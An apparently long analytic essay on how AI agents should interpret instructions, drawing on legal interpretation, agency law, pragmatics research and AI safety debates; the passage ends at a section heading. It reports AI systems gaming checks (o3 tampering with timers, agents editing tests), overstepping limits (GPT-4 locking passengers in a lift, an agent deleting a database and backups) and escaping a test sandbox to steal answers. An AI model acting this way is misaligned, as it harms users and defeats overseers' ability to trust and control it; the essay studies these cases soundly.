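People who read a public sign usually can't ask what it means, as a servant often can. In 1958 the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart concluded that general words have a core of settled cases and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones, where a judge has to decide on grounds other than the word's meaning.

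The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied that even the core depends on purpose. Suppose some patriots want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule forbids it. Fuller also imagined a rule against sleeping in railway stations. One passenger has nodded off while sitting upright, waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning. Another has settled down on a bench with a blanket and pillow but hasn't fallen asleep yet. Only the first is breaking the rule as worded, though it was hardly meant for people like him.

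This dispute resembles a later one between two schools of judges. Textualists give priority to a law's wording, while purposivists give more weight to what the law was meant to achieve. *LegalBench* (2023), a set of legal tests for language models, describes a strict form of textualism in which only the text of a statute counts. The best argument for textualism is that people need to know in advance what the law requires. Someone deciding whether to ride a skateboard through the park can read the sign but not the minutes of the council meeting, and should be able to predict how a court will rule. The best argument for purposivism is fidelity to the lawmakers' aims, since a judge who bans the war memorial follows the council's words without advancing its aims.

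*Speaking of Language* (2026) explains that textualists look for the ordinary meaning that members of the public would give a text. They are not literalists like the genies in stories. The textualist judge Antonin Scalia dissented in *Smith v. United States*, the case of the man who traded a gun for drugs. He wrote that someone who asks whether you use a cane wants to know whether you walk with one, not whether your grandfather's hangs in the hall. So both schools could accept the reasonable-recipient standard and still disagree about how much a reasonable recipient would read into the words.

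How much weight an AI agent should give to an instruction's purpose over its wording seems to depend on who relies on the instruction. Nobody else relies on the exact wording of a hurried "Clean up this folder", so purpose should count for a lot. But hundreds of staff may rely on a company's rule that records are deleted after 30 days, and an agent that kept some longer to serve the rule's aims, without telling them, would disrupt their plans.

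### How people and models weigh text against purpose

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, compared ordinary readers with language models on cases like Fuller's. They asked 115 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that someone had broken a rule. Each of the four rules, including the one about vehicles, came with cases that violated its text, its purpose, both or neither. One rule bans dogs from a restaurant to stop unruly pets from disturbing customers. A blind man with a well-trained guide dog violates only its text, and a man with a naughty monkey violates only its purpose.

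Text and purpose both affected people's ratings, and violating the text raised them by about three points. Both also affected the ratings of the four models in the first experiment, even in cases written after the models' training data ended. In a later experiment, the average ratings of four newer, cheaper models had a median correlation of 0.91 with people's.

The balance between text and purpose isn't fixed, even among people. In earlier human data that Nunes and colleagues reanalysed, some participants had to answer within 4 seconds and others had to wait 15. Those who waited gave the text more weight and the purpose less:

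| Participants | Effect of violating the text | Effect of violating the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Answered within 4 seconds | +48 points | +39 points |
| Waited 15 seconds | +66 points | +24 points |

The figures are the approximate percentage-point change in how often people judged that someone had broken the rule. So a reasonable recipient considers both the text of a rule and its purpose, and gives the text more weight when given time to think. It would be useful to know whether the same is true of instructions, since people may treat a sign on a restaurant door more strictly than a request from a colleague.

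Nunes and colleagues found that the models' answers varied less than people's did, even after adjusting the models' randomness to match. Someone who tries to decide what is reasonable by asking one model the same question a hundred times may therefore see a consensus that a hundred people wouldn't have.

### Acting on someone else's behalf

Statutes address the public at large. The law of agency is closer to an AI user's situation, because it concerns one person, the principal, who asks another, the agent, to act for them and under their control. Employees, lawyers and estate agents are all agents in this sense.

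An agent's actual authority is what the principal has authorised, either expressly or by implication. If you ask a friend to sell your car for at least £5,000, you have expressly authorised that sale and implicitly authorised whatever is necessary or incidental to it, such as advertising the car and showing it to buyers. You probably haven't authorised your friend to accept a motorbike in exchange, even one worth £6,000.

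The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law published in 2006, defines actual authority by what the agent reasonably believes the principal wishes, given what the principal has communicated. The agent must hold the belief, and the belief must be reasonable. A friend who sincerely but foolishly thinks you would love a motorbike fails the second requirement. A friend who knows you hate motorbikes fails the first, even if your words would have led a stranger to think a swap was fine.

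Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies these rules to AI. He notes that under the Restatement, agents must interpret instructions by making reasonable inferences about what the principal wants. He also draws on the legal scholar Deborah DeMott, who observes that principals sometimes leave instructions vague on purpose because they expect the agent to be better placed to decide when the time comes. Reasonable interpretation can occasionally mean departing from an explicit instruction, and in some circumstances an agent has to ask the principal.

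These duties might work together in the case of the order to delete every ".tmp" file, one of which held a report's unsaved pages. If the agent finds the pages, it has good reason to think the user wouldn't want that file deleted, even though the order clearly covers it. The Restatement also requires agents to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts they know the principal would want. So the agent should leave that file alone and tell the user what is in it.

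Kolt borrows an example instruction from the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman: make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction doesn't specify the platform, the products or the acceptable methods of selling them. Kolt thinks that simple rules such as "do nothing illegal" would help but wouldn't be enough. He suggests giving agents an overarching duty of loyalty to the user and training them to be uncertain about what their principals want so that they ask more readily, though he accepts that asking has drawbacks.

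For now this is mostly an analogy. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI systems don't currently count as legal agents. Kolt adds that it is unclear how to determine what an AI agent "knows" or "should know", which makes the test of reasonable belief hard to apply directly. A developer could avoid part of this difficulty by asking what a competent person with the same input would have concluded, without deciding whether the system believes anything.

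Agency law also covers the case where an agent talks the user into accepting the loss of the photographs. This is ratification, a principal's later approval of something the agent had no authority to do. It can have the same legal effect as authority, but it doesn't change what the agent could reasonably have believed beforehand. Ratification generally doesn't bind a principal who approved without knowing the important facts, so an agent can't obtain authority by giving a misleading account of what it did.

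### Testing legal methods on rules for models

Companies also write general rules for their models, and different models may interpret the same rule differently. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, describe telling GPT-4, an early OpenAI model, to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. Passengers had mentioned a deadly virus and a strict lockdown, and when a couple insisted on going to the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the lift to keep them safe. It had read the rule against harm so broadly that the couple could hardly have predicted its interpretation.

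To measure disagreement, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. Five openly available models judged whether the responses in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, including one about desiring only humanity's benefit, this happened in over 85% of conversations. When a narrow reading of the text and a broad reading based on purpose led to opposite verdicts, all five models leaned towards the broad reading on average.

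They measured the judges' disagreement as the entropy of their verdicts, −Σ P(*y*) log₂ P(*y*), where P(*y*) is the share of judges who reached verdict *y*. The score is 0 if all five judges agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two.

As one remedy, He and colleagues told the judges how to interpret the rules. They wrote twelve instructions based on textualism, purposivism and more specific legal maxims, and tried them on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. For all five, the judges disagreed most, or nearly most, when given no instruction. But because the researchers had picked rules on which the uninstructed models disagreed unusually often, almost any change to the prompt might have looked like an improvement. Some rules also benefited from only a few of the instructions.

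Their other remedy was to rewrite the rules. This time a single model judged each case under all twelve interpretive instructions, and another model revised the rules' wording to make the verdicts more consistent.

| Original rule (shortened) | Rewritten rule (shortened) | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and slavery | Don't promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
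| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Don't infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |

The drop is large, but the first two rules now require less. A response containing a cake recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so a strict reader could say it breaks the original rule, but nobody could say it condones torture. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. Agreement among interpreters makes a rule predictable, which is what textualists want from it, but He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent verdicts may not match what the rule's author intended.

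### A Genie coefficient

Nobody has yet measured how well agents meet the reasonable-recipient standard in general. Schneier and Raghavan (2026) propose a way to do it in their IEEE Spectrum essay, *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*. The coefficient, whose name is a pun on the Gini coefficient of inequality, would measure the gap between what a user asked for and what the AI did, judged by what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean.

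They describe two kinds of failure. In a Dionysus failure, named after the god who granted Midas his golden touch, the agent follows the literal instruction but produces a result nobody wanted. For example, an agent asked to deal with spam calls changes the user's phone number. In a golem failure, the agent gets the user what they wanted but does damage on the way. For example, an agent told to buy a concert ticket poses as millions of buyers to jump the queue. One task can involve both failures. Ordinary errors, such as fetching the wrong quarter's figures, don't count, and neither do cases where an outsider tricks the agent.

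A golem failure can be called a failure of interpretation even though the agent knew the user wanted a ticket, because a reasonable recipient takes an order to include limits on how to carry it out. Lieber's servant would also be disobeying if he stole the meat.

Schneier and Raghavan suggest testing agents in realistic copies of real systems, with tempting shortcuts and some tasks that no one could complete honestly. The same request could appear in several contexts that call for different actions. They would score the two failures separately and together, judge agents by their worst behaviour, and weight each failure by the harm it would do. Suppose one agent takes a bad shortcut in four tasks out of a hundred, each with a harm of 1, while another does so only once but destroys photographs, with a harm of 20. The second agent fails less often, but its weighted total is 20, compared with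 4 for the first.

They would also run each model inside different harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and controls how freely it can act, to find out which restrictions help. They would check that the agent completes its task, since one that refused everything or asked endless questions could otherwise earn a perfect score.

So far the coefficient is a proposal without a formula or results. The hardest part will probably be getting judges to agree. Schneier and Raghavan mention the programmer Simon Willison, who asked Anthropic's Fable to track down a stray scroll bar. It found the bug, but in doing so it opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tool and set up a local web server. People would disagree about whether that was diligent or went well beyond the request. The three students who labelled DelegationBench agreed on only about half of its scenarios, which suggests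 that a score should at least come with a measure of how much the judges disagreed.

### Reasonable by whose standards?

The reasonable reading of an instruction depends on where people come from and what they know. In a British meeting, "tabling" a proposal means putting it forward for discussion, while in an American one it means postponing it. A database engineer who says "Drop the customer table" wants the table and its contents deleted. A manager editing a report might use the same words to mean that the table shouldn't appear on page 6. If an agent with access to the database interprets the manager's words as an engineer would, the company could lose its customer records.

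Courts have faced this problem too. In *Frigaliment v. B.N.S.* (1960), a Swiss buyer ordered "chicken" from an American seller and received birds fit only for stewing. The buyer argued that in the poultry trade the word meant young birds suitable for frying. The seller was new to the trade, so the buyer had to show either that the seller knew of this usage or that it was too widespread to miss. The buyer showed neither and lost. The judge asked what these two parties could fairly expect of each other, rather than what "chicken" means to people in general or to experts.

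The standard also takes into account what the agent knows about an unusual user. Suppose a user has always called their photographs "the junk" and has twice corrected the agent for taking this as an insult. When they type "Back up the junk", a stranger might look for a spam folder, but a reasonable recipient in the agent's position would back up the photographs. American contract law has a similar rule. If one party knows what the other means by a term, and the other doesn't know of any different meaning, the known meaning normally prevails over the dictionary meaning.

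A critic could say that if we keep adding what the recipient knows, the "reasonable" reading becomes simply the best guess at the speaker's intention, which would mean the intentionalists were right. The reasonable reading and the speaker's intention do match when the evidence is good, but they still differ in cases like Sally's, where everything Harry could see pointed to the wrong tie. Someone who cares about what Sally wanted will say that Harry got it wrong, even though someone judging his conduct would not fault him.

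Which background knowledge to include is also a more pressing question for AI agents than for servants, because an agent with access to a user's email may have read ten years of messages that the user has largely forgotten. In a leading English contract case from 1998, Lord Hoffmann limited the relevant background to what was reasonably available to both parties. Suppose a user tells an agent "Clean up this folder", and the folder contains their wedding photographs. The agent finds an old message in which the user told a friend that they never wanted to see the photographs again. That might be a good reason to ask about the photographs first. But the user didn't write the message for the agent and may not know the agent has seen it, so the agent shouldn't treat the instruction as an order to delete them.

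## Whether misaligned behaviour comes from misreading instructions

An agent that deletes a user's wedding photographs because of an old email has misread the user. Researchers disagree about how often misreading causes misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what an AI system's users or developers want. Some people describe alignment as getting machines to do what we mean. Others expect a capable system to understand us well and perhaps do something else anyway. If misreading is the main cause, AI systems should become safer as they get better at understanding language, but if it isn't, a system could understand every instruction and still be dangerous.

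### Genies and King Midas

People who blame misaligned behaviour on misreading often start from folklore. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and lost his bread, his wine and his daughter. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Schneier and Raghavan argue that Midas got what he asked for but couldn't list all the exceptions beforehand, and they think nobody who gives tasks to an AI agent can either. An insurer's AI agent, told to clear a backlog of claims, might deny them all. In their essay on the Genie coefficient, they point out that a friend we ask for coffee won't bring raw beans or take a stranger's cup. They think AI can't yet supply this kind of unstated context.

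The philosopher Nick Bostrom called such failures "perverse instantiation" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The term describes a system satisfying the criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the programmers who defined it. A system whose goal is to make us smile might paralyse our facial muscles into permanent grins, and one whose goal is to make us happy might put electrodes in our brains.

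The best-known examples of machines taking us too literally come from Bostrom, but he doesn't explain them as misreadings. He says the AI may well understand that we meant something else. Its goal, though, is to make us happy rather than to do what its programmers had in mind.

### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a device that has no understanding at all. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about advanced AI. His device, the Outcome Pump, contains a tiny time machine and keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. In his example, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you are in a wheelchair and can't reach her. The device doesn't accept English, so you use a photograph to pick out her body and define the outcome so that a reset becomes less likely the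 further she gets from the centre of the building.

The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If you had ruled out explosions, she might have fallen from a window and broken her neck. The device also has a button to press if you regret your wish, and it treats any future in which you press the button as extremely bad. That doesn't help, because a burning beam kills you before you can reach the button.

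The Outcome Pump doesn't interpret language, so misreading can't explain its failure. It goes wrong because you care about your mother's life, her health, her state of mind and much else, while the device takes account only of her distance from the building. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." In a note added in May 2024, he complains that people cite the essay as a prediction that advanced AI would struggle to understand human values. He says the essay is about how complicated those values are, and therefore how much somebody has to put into a system to give it the right goals.

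The story makes a good case that a powerful enough device will sacrifice whatever its goal leaves out, but it doesn't settle whether anyone would build an AI system like the Outcome Pump.

### Loosemore's objection

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, thinks stories of AI disaster contradict themselves. The stories he criticises include one from the psychologist Gary Marcus, in which a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure puts us all on a dopamine drip. In another, from Yudkowsky, developers train a neural network to recognise smiling faces and use it as an AI's measure of human happiness, and the AI fills the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles. Bill Hibbard, who had debated this with Yudkowsky, objected that an AI able to take over the galaxy could surely tell a picture from a person.

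Loosemore says these stories rely on what he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. The AI concludes that people would be happiest on a drip, and even when everyone protests, it never considers that its reasoning might be wrong. But an intelligent system would know that its concepts are imprecise, that new information can overturn old conclusions, and that its own reasoning contains errors. Developers could also add code that makes it check with them whenever its plans seem to conflict with their intentions.

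Yudkowsky had considered such a check and called it an extremely good idea, but he saw how it could fail. If the AI's goal is for its programmers to be satisfied with the code, the best way to achieve that might be to rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why a system that has to check its plans would rewire anyone's brain without checking that plan first.

MIRI's Rob Bensinger gave the main reply to arguments like Loosemore's in an essay whose title became a slogan, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". Suppose an AI has the goal of maximising smiles, and its engineers explain that they meant happiness. The AI can fully believe them, but it will change its plans only if its design makes it act on what they meant. The engineers have to build that in at the start, before the system is clever enough to help them do it properly.

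I think Loosemore is right that nothing forces developers to build a system that ignores protests, and the brain-rewiring example does look contrived. But he assumes too quickly that a system that doubts its conclusions will also doubt its goal. A system can allow for error in every factual conclusion and still have no reason to follow what its developers meant rather than what they wrote. His checking code would supply that reason, so the remaining dispute is mostly about how hard it is to write checking code that works.

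### Specifications and instructions

Much of this argument confuses instructions with specifications. A user gives a trained model an instruction in ordinary language, which the model can interpret. A developer trains a model using a specification, which defines the goal formally, often as a reward function that scores the model's behaviour. Training adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common, whether or not that behaviour is what the developer meant to reward. The model may never see the reward function.

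Suppose developers train an agent to tidy folders and give it a point for every megabyte it frees. Photographs are large, so training will favour deleting them. When a user later types "Clean up this folder", the agent may understand that the user wants to keep the photographs but still have a strong tendency to delete them.

An agent can learn the wrong thing even from a good specification. Suppose the developers do penalise lost photographs, but every folder used in training keeps its photographs in a subfolder called "Photos". The agent may learn to spare only that subfolder.

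| What went wrong | Result | Would understanding language better fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the instruction | It deletes drafts because it took "clean up" to cover them | Yes |
| The reward left something out | It deletes photographs because training rewarded free space | Only if the agent also gives weight to what people meant |
| The agent learned something other than what the developers rewarded | It spares a subfolder instead of photographs | Not by itself |

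The user sees missing files in every case, so they can't tell the cause from the result alone. Agents also often receive an instruction and a specification together. In another example from Schneier and Raghavan, a coding agent has to make software pass its tests, and it edits the tests to suppress the failures. They suggest it may have followed its instructions literally. It may instead have understood that the user wanted working software, but learned in training that passing tests earns points.

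### Treating the reward as evidence

One response to bad specifications is to have the system read them more as it would read an instruction. In 2017, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan, whose later work on literal and pedagogic robots came up earlier, joined Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others in proposing inverse reward design. Instead of maximising the stated reward, the robot treats it as evidence about the true reward, meaning what the designer actually wants:

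P(true | stated) ∝ P(stated | true) × P(true)

Here P(true) is how plausible a candidate for the true reward is before considering the stated reward, and P(stated | true) is how likely a designer with that true reward would be to write the stated one. The method assumes that designers choose a stated reward because it produces good behaviour in the environments they have in mind. The calculation resembles the pragmatic listener's in the Rational Speech Acts model, with a reward function in place of words.

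In the paper's main example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. The robot then comes to lava, which the designer never thought about. The stated reward doesn't penalise lava, so a robot that maximised that reward would walk through the lava to save time.

Some invented numbers show how inverse reward design avoids this. Suppose crossing the lava saves time worth 2 points, and the robot starts with a 10% suspicion that lava is disastrous, with a penalty of 100. The designer's environment contained no lava, so a designer who dreaded lava and one who didn't mind it would have written the same reward. The stated reward is therefore no evidence either way, and the suspicion stays at 10%. Crossing is worth 2 − (0.1 × 100) = −8, so the robot goes round. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot was more cautious still and judged each route by its worst plausible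 reward.)

Now suppose the designer had been looking at lava while writing, and that designers who think lava is disastrous would leave it out only 1% of the time, while those who think it harmless would leave it out half the time. The robot's estimate of the chance that lava is disastrous falls to about 0.2%, so it crosses, with an expected gain of about 1.8 points. The robot can therefore learn from an omission only if the designer had a reason to mention what was left out. The same is true of omissions by users, who may not mention the photographs in a folder because they have forgotten about them.

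The method can't help with a danger that is missing from every possible true reward the robot considers. If none of them gives any weight to lava, the robot will become confident in a wrong answer and stop being cautious.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used inverse reward design to distinguish systems that "do what we mean" from those that "do what we say". He suggested that the first kind optimises a hidden objective that it has to infer, while the second optimises an objective its designers have written down. He thought we might want both, with a core that infers what we want and a separate part that obeys certain orders. The system would then shut down when told to, even if it was sure we were making a mistake.

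Shah later decided that the definition was flawed, because many systems optimise something they can't observe directly. For example, an irrigation controller might estimate the moisture deep in the soil and try to keep it high, but it isn't working out what anybody meant. The important part is how the hidden quantity is connected to the evidence people give. Still, his suggestion about shutting down seems good, because a system that obeys only its best guess about our wishes can be unsafe if that guess is wrong.

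### Whether language models changed the picture

Language models revived this dispute because they follow ordinary instructions without anyone writing a reward function for each task. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that this should have made MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He accepted that they had never expected advanced AI to lack an understanding of human values. But he thought they had expected it to be hard to write down a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does, and hard to get an AI to care about that function. He thought GPT-4 had gone a long way towards solving the first problem, since anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer.

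Barnett has reasonable evidence about what MIRI used to say. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares described Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room when told to fill a cauldron, as a fairly realistic picture of AI. He said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Bensinger has also conceded that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to become as good at language as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early.

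MIRI's side replied that the hard part had always been getting an AI to care about what its developers intended. A passage that Barnett quotes from the institute's research agenda draws an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable for the sake of reproduction, but people who learn this don't decide that contraception is abhorrent. An AI could likewise learn what its developers intended without caring about it.

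Barnett answered that he wasn't talking about understanding alone. GPT-4 carried out what people meant, which is more than being able to describe it.

A further reply is that good behaviour from a weak system is limited evidence of how a strong one will behave. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI wants to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only in ordinary ways, so it behaves exactly as intended until it becomes able to implant electrodes in the sponsor's brain. On the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?" similarly argues that an AI might act nicely 95% of the time for many reasons, most of which don't imply that it is 95% nice. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Soares why mostly helpful chatbots shouldn't give us hope, he too turned to the comparison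 with evolution.

Barnett seems right about specification. Developers can now describe a goal in English and have a model judge whether an outcome meets it, which would have been a remarkable advance in 2007. But even if the model judges ordinary cases well, it may not be safe to have a system maximise the model's score. If the model wrongly approves one plan in a million, a system that searches a billion plans will find about a thousand of these errors, and some of them could score higher than any plan that meets the goal. The smile detector has the same problem, and an average person's judgement might too.

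The argument about weak systems is harder to assess, because it predicts good behaviour for now whether or not things will go wrong later. Barnett's view is easier to test. He didn't expect AIs of the near future to fail dramatically at filling the cauldron or at similar tasks. In April 2026, according to Schneier and Raghavan, an agent ran into a problem during a routine job at a company, tried to solve it, and deleted the company's database and all its backups. That is fairly close to flooding the room while filling the cauldron. One incident among a vast number of ordinary successes doesn't refute Barnett, but it shows that such failures still happen.

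### How well models work out what people meant

If misreading causes much misaligned behaviour, models should do badly on tests of implied meaning, and earlier models did. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tested models on exchanges in which one person asks a yes-or-no question and the other answers indirectly. Someone who is asked "Did you leave fingerprints?" and replies "I wore gloves" means no. For most models, the test checked whether they assigned a higher probability to the exchange ending with "which means no" than with "which means yes".

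| Who answered | Correct on 600 exchanges |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 50% |
| Models trained only to predict text, without examples | about 51–61% |
| GPT-4, added in a later revision | about 82% |
| People, on average | 86% |

GPT-4 reached human level when prompted to reason step by step. The models that did much better than the rest had trained on examples that each came with its own instruction. Models trained on conversations, or with one instruction for a whole dataset, stayed close to chance. So models seem to have acquired much of the skill, or at least begun to show it, from training on a wide variety of instructions.

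Three years later, Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, gave several models 520 questions about white lies, indirect requests, irony, metaphor and remarks that break Grice's maxims. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored above the human average when its prompt included a short summary of Grice's theory. The summary improved every model's score, by up to 9.6 percentage points, and in larger models just naming the theory added 1 to 3 points. Because a reminder helped this much, the models had probably been failing partly because they weren't using what they had already learned. GPT-4o is now old, so current systems would probably score at least this well.

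A harder question is whether a right answer shows understanding or just familiar wording. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, propose a definition, which they first circulated in 2025, based on how a model's responses are distributed when it receives the same prompt many times. A model comprehends intent if two conditions hold:

- Prompts with the same intent produce the same distribution of responses, however people word them.
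- Prompts with different intents produce different distributions.

They divide the variation in a model's responses into three shares. One comes from changes in intent, one from changes in wording, and one from the model answering an identical prompt differently. They asked five open models for numerical estimates on subjects such as travel and personal finance. To vary the wording, they translated each question through a series of languages and back into English.

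Changes in intent accounted for about 20% of the variation in the two smallest models and about 50% in the three larger ones. The larger models were also more sensitive to wording. They scored higher on a combined measure that rises with the share of variation due to intent and falls with the share due to wording, but a model with 12 billion parameters did nearly as well as one with 70 billion.

This is a useful measure of whether rephrasing a request will change the result. But it measures consistency, and Kunievsky and Evans acknowledge that a model can pass while being wrong. It could even pass while being disobedient. An agent that empties the folder whenever a user wants it sorted, and sorts it whenever a user wants it emptied, satisfies both conditions as long as it does so regardless of wording. So the definition captures whether a model can tell intentions apart, but not whether it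 carries them out.

Most other tests also leave open whether misaligned behaviour comes from misreading instructions. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) survey the field in *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models* and find that researchers commonly test models by asking them to choose the right interpretation from a list. These tests don't measure what a model does afterwards, so an agent that correctly picks "the user wants to keep the photographs" may still delete them.

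### Whether models act on what they understand

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, looked inside the models for the gap between understanding a user's intent and acting on it. Kwon wrote pairs of messages in which someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse. In one message, the sender first says that they are proud of it and don't usually share what they make. In the other, they first ask for blunt criticism, and the rest of the message is identical. A model that acts on the proud sender's intent should admire the birdhouse and not offer to improve it.

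Kwon then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the sender's intent from the numbers inside a model just before it replies. On Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, the probe was right every time at its best layer, even for phrasings that weren't in its training data. A classifier based only on which words the messages contained did no better than chance. Yet the model did what the proud senders wanted in only 65% of its replies to them, and gave unrequested feedback in the rest.

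Kwon could also steer the model, by adding a fixed pattern of numbers at a later layer while it was writing. This raised the figure to 98%. The probe was equally accurate on all six of the main models, but only three showed a clear gap in behaviour:

| Model | Respected the wish for recognition | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
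| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The probe also did well when senders never stated what they wanted. Someone who says the birdhouse is a birthday present for their mother probably hopes for appreciation, and someone who is putting it in a portfolio probably wants criticism. The probe identified these intents 87–95% of the time, though here the intents were easier to infer from the words alone.

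This is some of the most direct evidence that a model can register what someone means and then not act on it. But a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Steering pushes every reply in one direction, so it isn't quite the same as making the model act on its own understanding. When Kwon used it on replies to senders who had asked for criticism, the share who got any fell from 77% to 7% on one Qwen model and from 80% to 12% on the other.

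All six models are small, and someone sharing a birdhouse isn't giving an order, so a large agent told to clean up a folder might behave differently. Telling Qwen2.5-3B plainly what the sender wanted closed most of the gap, raising its score to 93%, while vague advice to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45%.

Evidence about larger models and real tasks comes from reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by a method its developers didn't intend. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model did this in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research-engineering tasks. For example, when asked to make a program faster, it might tamper with the timer. After one such attempt, METR asked o3 ten times whether its approach had followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time.

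That is hard to describe as a misreading. Admittedly, o3 was answering afterwards, and being asked whether it had done the right thing was a strong hint. It may not have considered the user's intention at all while it was working. But even then, it failed to pay attention to the user's meaning, since it worked that meaning out easily when asked.

The problem has persisted since o3. In July 2026, Schneier and Raghavan report, OpenAI gave an unreleased model a hacking test inside an isolated environment. The model escaped onto the internet and broke into another company to steal the answers. Schneier and Raghavan present this and the deleted database as modern genie stories. But a model capable of that break-in could very probably have explained that the testers wanted it to solve the problems itself. Schneier and Raghavan don't say whether anyone asked it. Schneier (2026) notes in *Measuring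 the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* that the UK's AI Security Institute now tracks cheating when it evaluates leading models. He expects such behaviour to become rarer, just as models have become less vulnerable to hostile instructions hidden in their input.

On this evidence, misreading explains some bad behaviour but probably not the most worrying cases. Some requests are still unclear, and a model can guess wrong about what "clean up" covers. But a system that cheats on a test has usually been told clearly enough what to do. Its training is a more likely cause, because a reward function that counts passed tests also rewards undetected cheating.

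### Whether intended meaning is the right target

In 2018 the American AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants, which is often called intent alignment. He compares it to a human assistant who is trying their hardest to help. The assistant may misunderstand a request or lack an important fact, but we wouldn't say they were working against us. By this definition, an agent that honestly misreads "Clean up this folder" has made a mistake but is still aligned, while one that understands the request and fakes the result is not. So part of the dispute is about what "alignment" means. Someone who uses Christiano's definition will say that misreading never causes misalignment, but can still agree that it causes accidents.

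His definition also refers to what the operator wants, which may differ from what they meant. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, of Google DeepMind, separated several such targets in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). They come apart in the earlier case of the user who ordered every ".tmp" file deleted, including the one with their unsaved pages:

| What the agent aims to follow | What it does with the file |
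|---|---|
| The user's instructions | Deletes it |
| The user's intentions | Deletes it, because the user meant exactly what they typed |
| Preferences the user's behaviour reveals | Keeps it, if the user has always recovered unsaved work before |
| What the user would want if rational and informed | Keeps it |
| The user's interests | Keeps it, and perhaps backs up the rest of the report |
| Moral values | Also considers other people, such as a co-author who wrote some of the pages |

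Gabriel finds problems with aligning AI to instructions, intentions, preferences or interests. An agent that follows instructions literally can produce results the person didn't want, as in the story of King Midas. People can also intend things that are foolish or harm others, and an agent that understood a fraudster's intentions perfectly would be more effective at helping with the fraud. Preferences have similar faults, and serving one person's interests can still harm others. Gabriel therefore favours aligning AI with values. Because people disagree about values, he looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse.

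The case of the unsaved pages suggests that an agent shouldn't aim only at what the user meant, even when the request is harmless. But the further it moves from that meaning, the harder its choices are to check. Users can check fairly easily whether an agent did what they typed, and can usually say whether it did what they meant. It is much harder for them to check a claim about what they would have wanted if they had known more, or about what is good for them. An agent that keeps one file and explains why has departed only slightly from what the user meant. It would need a much better argument to reorganise the user's whole report on the same grounds.

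## How far an AI agent should go beyond the words it was given

An agent that leaves one file out of a mass deletion and tells the user why goes only slightly beyond the words of the instruction. Agents have to decide how far to go in almost every task, and they can go too far or not far enough.

An agent reads an instruction too narrowly if it does what the words require but leaves out something the user obviously wanted. Told to clean up a folder, it might remove the temporary files but leave the empty subfolders that held them. An agent reads an instruction too broadly if it does things the user didn't ask for and may not want. It might also empty the recycling bin, or uninstall the program that keeps creating the temporary files.

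Reading an instruction too narrowly usually does less damage than reading it too broadly. The user sees the empty subfolders and gives another instruction, whereas they may not discover that a program is gone until they need it. But sometimes the narrow reading does more damage, as in the earlier case where the agent loses the report's unsaved pages by deleting exactly the files the user named.

### The case for leaning each way

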